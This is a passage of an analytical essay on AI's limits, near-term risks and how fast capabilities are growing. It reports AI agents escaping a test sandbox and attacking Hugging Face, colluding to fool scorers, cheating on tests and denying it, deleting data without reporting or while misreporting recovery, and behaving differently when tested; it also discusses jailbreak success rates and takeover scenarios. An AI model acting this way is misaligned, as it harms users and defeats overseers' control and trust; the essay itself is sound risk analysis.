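For most work, however, agents don't yet supply everything that is missing. Andon Labs put agents in charge of real businesses, and they could open accounts and hire staff but failed to find enough customers. According to the guide, OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which would be unnecessary if the models could do the engineers' work. Much of what an organisation knows also exists only in its employees' heads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan accepts that AI can learn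 to handle unusual cases, but he thinks it will often have to learn while doing real work inside real organisations.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main reply is that many of the limits lie outside AI, so a better model can't remove them. This is convincing for limits like the length of a study, since a two-year follow-up takes two years whoever runs it. It is less convincing for limits that people can choose to lift, because agents then don't have to overcome them. For example, a health service short of radiologists could change a rule that a radiologist must read every mammogram.

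General-purpose technology may be the wrong category for AI. In his 2022 chapter *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Garfinkel separates general-purpose technologies, of which there have been many, from revolutionary ones, which helped bring about changes as large as the adoption of farming or the Industrial Revolution. He thinks AI is likely to be a general-purpose technology and possibly a revolutionary one. It could be revolutionary if machines took over most human labour, because economic growth would then no longer depend on the supply of workers.

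Electricity never came close to that point, since every factory still needed people. Its history is therefore a good guide to how AI spreads only while people remain necessary. Garfinkel's argument shows that a slow start wouldn't rule out AI eventually making people unnecessary, but not that this will happen.

### The dispute over "normal"

Some critics object mainly to the name "AI as normal technology". A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, predicted that the phrase would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". People hear "normal" as "unimportant", although the essay of that name compares AI to electricity in its second sentence.

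"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments and companies should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. The guide to the paper explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Chatbots have already had social effects that surprised most observers, such as the delusions that some users develop after long conversations. According to the guide, "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it would not have made clear that the paper was arguing against the belief that AI needs an entirely different kind of response.

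*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI may spread slowly but denies that this makes it similar to earlier technologies. It argues that the slowness of institutions "tells you about institutions" and very little about the technology they are adopting. In its view, earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their thoughts, while AI imitates the thinking. The essay also disputes the comparison with personal computers, which were expensive and took decades to spread. It considers AI closer to search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years.

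The criticism about institutions is right, but Kapoor and Narayanan are mostly making a claim about effects, which depend as much on institutions as on the technology. The point about imitating thought is stronger, because it gives a specific reason why AI might take over complementary work that electricity left to people. The guide doesn't fully address this point, though it says the whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

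In their conversation, Cotra proposed two developments that Narayanan agreed would change his mind. One was a general personal assistant that, in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights "out of the box" well enough that people wanted to use it. The other was an AI company letting its own systems make important decisions across many areas. Narayanan's own example was a real-world skill that developers had produced entirely or mostly in the laboratory.

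GPT-6 Astra comes close to the assistant Cotra described, since it can manage calendars and fill in online forms, but agents still fail unpredictably at tasks they have done correctly before. This is less favourable to the normal-technology view than Narayanan expected in April 2025, but it does not overturn that view.

### When the enhancing view stops being accurate

The view that AI enhances people holds for a given kind of work only as long as a person using AI does better than AI working alone. Many trials compare only people working alone with people using AI, so they can't detect when this stops being true. Detecting it requires a third group in which AI works alone.

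After losing to IBM's Deep Blue at chess in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, which for a time beat the strongest computers. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner became useless around 2013. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that this happened in chess, but they attribute it to the computer's speed and think few other tasks are like chess. The essay replies that proving theorems isn't mainly a matter of speed.

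The proofs of November 2026 differ in whether AI enhanced human work. Alpöge guided Claude for months toward the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI was enhancing a mathematician's work. An AI system did nearly all the work on the proof of VP ≠ VNP, and it would be odd to say that it enhanced the work of the researchers who tidied up the paper.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74% without AI and 76% with GPT-4, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the doctors evidently gained little from using it. This result is only suggestive, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. MASAI can't show whether AI alone would read mammograms better than radiologists using AI, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone.

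People can also lose skills by relying on AI. In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may explain the fall.

AI will still work through other technologies when it operates without people. A program that reads mammograms without a radiologist needs a scanner, just as a radiologist does. But people don't describe a radiologist as an enhancement to the scanner, because the radiologist makes the decision. If AI agents chose the goals, ran the equipment and caught their own errors, it would be more accurate to call the other technologies their tools.

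A person could also remain in charge in name only. Cotra describes a future in which company heads have to accept whatever their AI systems recommend, because any firm that didn't would lose to its competitors. Narayanan answers that "we're definitely headed for that world", though he expects it to take decades and compares it to companies' dependence on the internet. The comparison is weak, because people still make the decisions at a company that depends on the internet.

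## What the limits imply for near-term risk

The common argument that AI is less dangerous because it is limited holds for some risks but not others. Present limits make it unlikely that a system could carry out a long plan of its own against human opposition, but they do little to prevent several other kinds of harm. An agent that can't run a café may still be good enough at breaking into computers to help a criminal. Some limits can themselves cause damage, as when an agent misreads an instruction.

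### AI as fuel for other dangers

In early 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, asked five of its researchers whether AI threatens human existence. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet* quotes Nidhi Kalra's answer that "AI is gas on the fire". She worried less about AI than about the fires, which were climate change, possible nuclear war, inequality and racial hostility. Edward Geist called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity". His examples, given in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), were machines that do what people ask for instead of what they want, and machines that make human mistakes faster and make more of them.

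Jeff Alstott also saw AI as an aid to people, but he was much more alarmed. He argued that lack of knowledge has been the main barrier to making biological weapons, that special equipment is no longer much of an obstacle, and that AI could supply the knowledge. Among the panelists, Kalra and Jonathan Welburn did not think AI was currently an irreversible threat, Alstott and Benjamin Boudreaux thought it did threaten humanity's future, and Geist was unsure.

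Calling AI an amplifier therefore doesn't settle how dangerous it is. Suppose 1,000 people would like to cause some disaster, one in 1,000 of them has the knowledge, and one in ten of those could also manage the practical work. The expected number of capable attackers is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1

If AI gives the knowledge to one in ten of the 1,000, the number rises from 0.1 to 10. But if only one person in 10,000 could manage the practical work, the same help raises the number from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is still very small. AI multiplies the danger by 100 in both cases, so Alstott's fear depends on his belief that the practical work has become easy.

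### RAND's study of human extinction

For RAND's May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to refute it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they ignored any disaster that left enough survivors to rebuild the species. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

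They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The result for diseases was less clear. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover eventually. To leave 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The team thought that engineered diseases might come close to this, but that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI would then have to find and kill those communities after losing the people who ran its power stations and data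 centres. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study as concluding that "we cannot rule out the possibility."

Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave people nowhere to live. The study calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but adds that AI's contribution is unclear, since the danger lies in the gases and people could make them without AI.

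In every scenario, an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any were missing. Present systems clearly lack the fourth, because they depend on people to maintain their chips and electricity supply.

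The phrase "no plausible way" applies only to nuclear weapons, so the findings are less reassuring than it suggests. Vermeer himself says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could one day kill everyone.

### Objections to the study

Critics of the RAND study argue that killing everyone is the wrong test. An AI seeking power, or a group of people using one, would only have to make resistance seem hopeless. They point to the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. They add that an AI with lasting control could take as long as it liked over anything else, so extinction would not require a sudden, perfectly executed attack.

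The example leaves out the German army, which had already overrun much of the country and could occupy the rest. An AI would need an equivalent, such as robots, human allies or control of systems that people can't do without. The critics reply that it could hire people or deceive them. Their general point is sound, because taking control is easier than killing everyone, but this doesn't show that present systems are anywhere near able to take control.

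They also object to how the study treats nuclear war. The study's researchers considered two of its three routes to nuclear war serious risks, those in which AI deceives the people who can order a launch or gains unauthorised access to the weapons. The study sets these two routes aside only because some people would survive.

RAND deliberately chose a narrow question and never said that smaller catastrophes were acceptable. But because the question is so narrow, the study has little bearing on near-term risk, most of which concerns disasters that would leave many survivors. AI may make such a disaster more likely even if no AI system acts. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 paper, argues that an AI arms race between two nuclear states could raise the chance of a first strike if it escalated into a military one. The two governments' beliefs about AI could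 then matter as much as its actual capabilities.

### How limited AI can raise several parts of a risk

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) takes a wider view than the RAND study. The federation is a think tank founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, and it consulted more than 300 people at workshops on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and military AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, paid for the work. The report analyses risk with a formula that is common in national security:

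risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or systems that might do harm, along with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting damage. AI can increase all three by giving attackers more skill, making systems harder to understand, and leaving people less time to respond. If risk is the product of the three and AI increased each by half, the risk would be 1.5³, or about 3.4 times as large. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the example shows how modest increases can combine into a large one.

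The formula also shows why limits don't always make AI safer. Unreliable tools reduce the threat from attackers who use them, but increase the vulnerability of a hospital or an army that depends on them. The federation warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a system too much when it is usually right, and of pilot projects that work well until they are used in real conditions.

Equally unreliable AI tools probably hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can try many targets and may lose little when most attempts fail, but a defender who stops only 95% of attacks has a serious problem.

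The federation finds risks in AI whether it is overhyped, an ordinary powerful technology or the start of something much more autonomous. If AI is overhyped, the dangers include fraud, wasted investment and offices that rely on systems that don't work. If it is like earlier general-purpose technologies, the dangers include careless adoption and the spread of harmful skills to people who lacked them. Loss of control becomes the main concern only if AI systems start to act for themselves.

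### When strength in one field is enough

A person who misuses AI can supply much of what it lacks by choosing the goal, interpreting unclear instructions and deciding what to do when a step fails. An AI system's weakness at open-ended work is therefore little protection against misuse if the system is strong at the part the person can't do.

An attempt to break into a computer either gains access or doesn't, so a program can check the result, and developers can train models on this task as they do on proofs and code. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, a 2025 paper, examines AI that attacks through computer networks. It notes that earlier research on catastrophic military AI concentrated on physical platforms, such as those that carry nuclear or biological weapons, and that nuclear states have indicated that they would prefer to keep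 AI out of launch decisions. An AI that attacks through networks could do great damage to power or water supplies even if it could do nothing else.

An incident in July 2026 showed how far these abilities had come. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents harmed a real company even though their goal was very narrow, to get a better test score.

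Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute produced similar behaviour. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during the tests. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, adds that the agents' unauthorised actions online involved a good deal of deception. These cases don't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had assigned the agents security problems.

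Test scores can also exaggerate AI's skill at cyberattacks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The average model passed 41.5% of them, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Without those passes, the average falls to 26.1%, and some models' scores had been up to five times too high. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. In the British institute's own cyber tests in July, all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). So a high score on such a test is weak evidence of skill unless somebody has read the record of how the model got it.

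Biological misuse is harder to assess. No program can check whether a laboratory procedure would work, so automatic training should help less than it does with computer attacks, and a person with a written answer must still do the practical work. The federation cautions that a high score on questions about viruses does not necessarily mean a model can help someone do harm. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do so.

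Those safeguards vary in effectiveness. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single attempt to get forbidden help will succeed. For biological weapons, the chance is 2.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively. If attempts were independent, someone with a 2.9% chance each time would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. A safeguard that blocks a request once will often block a similar one, but Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

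A low failure rate can still add up to many failures. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past various models' defences. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, but that was still 157,308 successes, and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Most participants were presumably hobbyists and professionals after the prize money, and the figures don't show how many of the answers would have helped someone who meant harm.

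### Harm from the limits themselves

An agent can also cause harm when nobody wants it to. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary they should respect. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal.

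| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of the best and worst language models differ by a factor of almost 80, so cheating is evidently not a fixed property of these models. The order of models with similar scores is uncertain. For example, the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

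As with success rates, very different behaviour can produce the same average. A model scores 4% if it always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheats 4% of the time in all of them.

Agents may behave worse in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely did so when working alone. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Even on a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

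A low score for a model on its own may therefore be weak evidence about a thousand copies working together. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so cheating by one agent made cheating by others more likely. A company that catches an agent cheating would also have to remove the cheating from the record that the other agents read.

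Harm of this kind also occurs in ordinary use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate live databases from test ones automatically. The agent had access to valuable data and didn't follow a clear instruction, and nothing in the harness stopped it. These failures were enough to cause harm without any malice or long-term planning.

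*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 such complaints from public posts. The largest named category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, or doing more than the user wanted. One would expect this of agents that guess instead of asking. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the reports and outright reward hacking in only 6.0%. Nearly 79% of the incidents did no lasting damage, while 3.4% caused severe or irreversible harm.

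Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model sorted them. They don't show how often failures occur, because people post about disasters and not about tasks that went well, but they are better evidence of the kinds of harm that occur. In most of them, an agent with too much access did something that a more capable assistant would have known not to do. Better models could reduce this harm, but if people trust them with more valuable systems, each remaining mistake will do more damage.

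AI agents can also harm people other than their users. In the Bottleneck Labs trials, agents invoiced strangers for work they hadn't ordered. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that such behaviour will carry over to higher-stakes settings. Research that Anthropic published in August supports this concern by showing that models that learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

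### Whether weak planning keeps AI under control

Loss of control usually means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 paper, notes that this scenario typically assumes AI at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that AI companies are not close to building a system that could threaten humanity, so the danger isn't pressing yet.

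The evidence about open-ended work supports this argument. To take control of anything important, an AI would have to find opportunities that nobody had described to it, deal with people who were trying to stop it, and carry out a plan over months. Agents that forgot to order a café's ingredients, or ran out of ideas within a few days of starting a business, are poorly suited to this. A failed attempt would also warn people, so the AI couldn't keep trying until something worked, as it can with a proof.

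Toby Ord's formulas for long tasks show how strong this protection is and how quickly it could disappear. Suppose a plan would take a skilled person 2,000 hours, about a year of work. The table gives an agent's chance of completing it for different values of h, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

| h | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 17 million |
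| 100 hours | 1 in a million | 1.5% |
| 500 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 1,000 hours | 25% | 35% |

These are not estimates of the chance of an AI takeover, because the formulas come from software tasks in which nobody opposed the agent, and they don't account for the possibility that thousands of copies could divide the work. But they show that as agents improve, the chance of success stays negligible over a wide range of h and then becomes substantial within another factor of ten, so the protection doesn't weaken steadily.

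So the argument holds only while the weakness lasts, and only if the evidence for it is accurate. If a test puts h at 100 hours when the true figure is 500, the constant-rate estimate is one in a million instead of 6%. Errors of this size are possible, since a change of harness settings nearly tripled one model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A low score shows what a system did under particular conditions, but a safety claim has to cover the best it could do, including with better tools, more money and a person helping it.

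The federation makes the same point about low scores, which can hide risks that appear only when a system has tools or a motivated user. It also describes "evaluation awareness", in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Such a model could look safer or weaker than it is. Cheating causes the opposite error by making a model look more skilled than it is. For most purposes the two errors are equally bad, but someone who relies on AI's weakness for safety should worry much more about scores that are too low.

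The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception to the argument. The agents escaped an environment meant to contain them and did things their developer had not authorised, so people lost control of them for a time. They did this without a grand plan, because escaping helped with a short task that had a clear score. Being good at tasks with checkable results can be enough to cause a small loss of control, though keeping control of something against determined opposition would require much more.

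People could also give up control without being forced to. Boudreaux told the RAND panel that he feared "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time", in which institutions gradually lose their ability to act. The Debrief describes similar work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, where many smaller harms weaken a society until some shock causes it to collapse. This could happen without an AI planning anything, if it were useful enough for people to keep handing over decisions, which is possible even with all the limits of present systems.

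### Policies that follow from each view

Those who expect the limits to last tend to favour resilience, which means making societies better able to withstand harm from any source. "AI as Normal Technology" takes this position. Vermeer wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would help even if AI turned out to be harmless. He also supports research on AI safety, because its methods also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

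Resilience is most convincing as a defence against misuse and accidents. Hospitals that can work without their computers for a week are safer from criminals, careless agents and ordinary breakdowns. Resilience helps less against an opponent that adapts to each defence, and it can't help after extinction. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) makes this objection and puts prevention first. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, saying that nobody should develop advanced AI without proof that people can control it.

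Vermeer rejects a shutdown, arguing that it makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. This overstates the case, because a delay postpones the benefits without giving them up. Suppose a one-year delay costs B in lost benefits and lowers the probability of a disaster that would cost L by an amount d. The delay is worthwhile when

d × L > B

A one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, assuming the disaster would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of benefits. Someone who cares a great deal about the benefits can still accept that delay.

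AI's limits affect this calculation through d. If no system could cause the disaster for decades, a delay now would barely reduce the risk, and money spent on resilience would do more good. If systems could become able to cause it within a few years, a delay might give people time to develop safeguards, but it might not reduce the risk at all if other developers carried on.

The federation's proposals draw on both approaches. It recommends better testing, security for the models, and independent review before institutions use AI in high-risk work such as military decisions. It would delay or restrict access to abilities that favour attackers and give defenders more help from AI. It also includes resilience, but warns against using this as an excuse for failing to prevent harm. Better testing and more technical staff in government have the widest appeal because they attract both people who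 think AI is overhyped and want to expose false claims, and people who fear losing control and want early warning.

Governments that wait for clear proof of danger may get it too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". The federation suggests asking what evidence would change any given policy, and whether that evidence would arrive in time. Evidence of misuse and accidents often does, because incidents are frequent and mostly small, as the user reports show. For loss of control, the last useful warning might be a test result that looks only slightly better than the previous one.

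## How quickly the limits could fall

AI's weakness at long, open-ended plans protects people, but it may not last. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months, and AI companies use their models to do part of the research for the next ones. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Critics respond that AI does much worse in real research than on benchmarks, and that research also needs computing power and experiments, which are hard to speed up.

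### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, whose data Ord and Zhao analysed, rates a model by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, since √(1 × 4) = 2. An agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

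The last step is to fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of length t. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is again the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The parameter b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons, 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, correspond to a b of about 1. With that b and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an agent would succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 25% of 120-hour tasks.

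An agent with a 40-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take people 40 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

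### The latest figures

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated doubling times of 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019.

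Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates holds. Going from 40-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of work, takes 5.6 doublings. At the newest rate, AI would reach that length about 20 months after GPT-6 Astra, in spring 2028. At the long-run rate, it would take three years.

Forecasts that assumed the slower rate have already proved too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 40 hours as the top of her likely range. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her guess was much too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then reached the top of her range three months early.

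### How far to trust the trend

The horizons of the best models are very uncertain. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model that succeeds on nearly every task in the set leaves few failures to use in fitting the curve. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates too.

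The growth rate is more dependable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treats human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

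Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but all the growth since GPT-5 was above 30 minutes, where the usual assumption works fairly well.

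### How AI research could speed itself up

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that progress will continue in the same way. The feedback argument gives a reason to expect it to accelerate. If AI does part of AI research, each new model helps produce the next one sooner, and that model helps even more.

Suppose a generation of AI systems takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The next three generations would take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. The total, including the first 12 months, would stay under 36 months however many generations followed.

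But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each generation needs d times as much work as the last and makes research a times as fast, then

time for the next generation = time for this one × d/a

With a at 1.5 and d at 1.3, the intervals are 12, 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months, so progress still accelerates, but much more gradually. With d at 1.6, they are 12, 12.8 and 13.7 months, so progress slows down even though AI keeps helping more. Progress keeps accelerating only if a stays above d.

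Computing power limits how much AI can speed up AI research. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, even instant thinking and coding would only double its speed. A company can partly get around this by choosing its experiments better. A researcher who can tell which two of ten planned experiments are worth running needs a fifth of the computing power. This ability, which AI researchers call "research taste", is a form of open-ended judgement.

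### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete tasks set by its own researchers. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day and that OpenAI still calls people "central to AI development".

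These figures come from real work, which makes them more informative than most benchmark scores. The low score for serving code is especially useful, since programming is supposed to be what AI does best. But the scores also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. Researchers may assign harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which requests fail and stop making them, which would exaggerate the progress.

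In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is weaker evidence than a count of finished tasks. Even if that 26% had taken no time at all and nothing else had changed, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast.

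An outside estimate of the speed-up appeared in November. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence. More computing power or staff could have the same effect.

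METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check that evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

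The AI Futures Project is best known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human abilities. Its authors then moved their own forecasts to later dates. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made those forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment.

The forecasters consider two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029. The second milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which they give a 35–65%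 chance of happening before 2028.

They start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74). That would put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

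A 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress also requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. If half of research time goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, the other half of the work has to go almost six times as fast.

The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 |
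| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods depends mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

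The agreement between the dates is less reassuring than it looks because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR misread the evidence, most of the dates will be wrong together.

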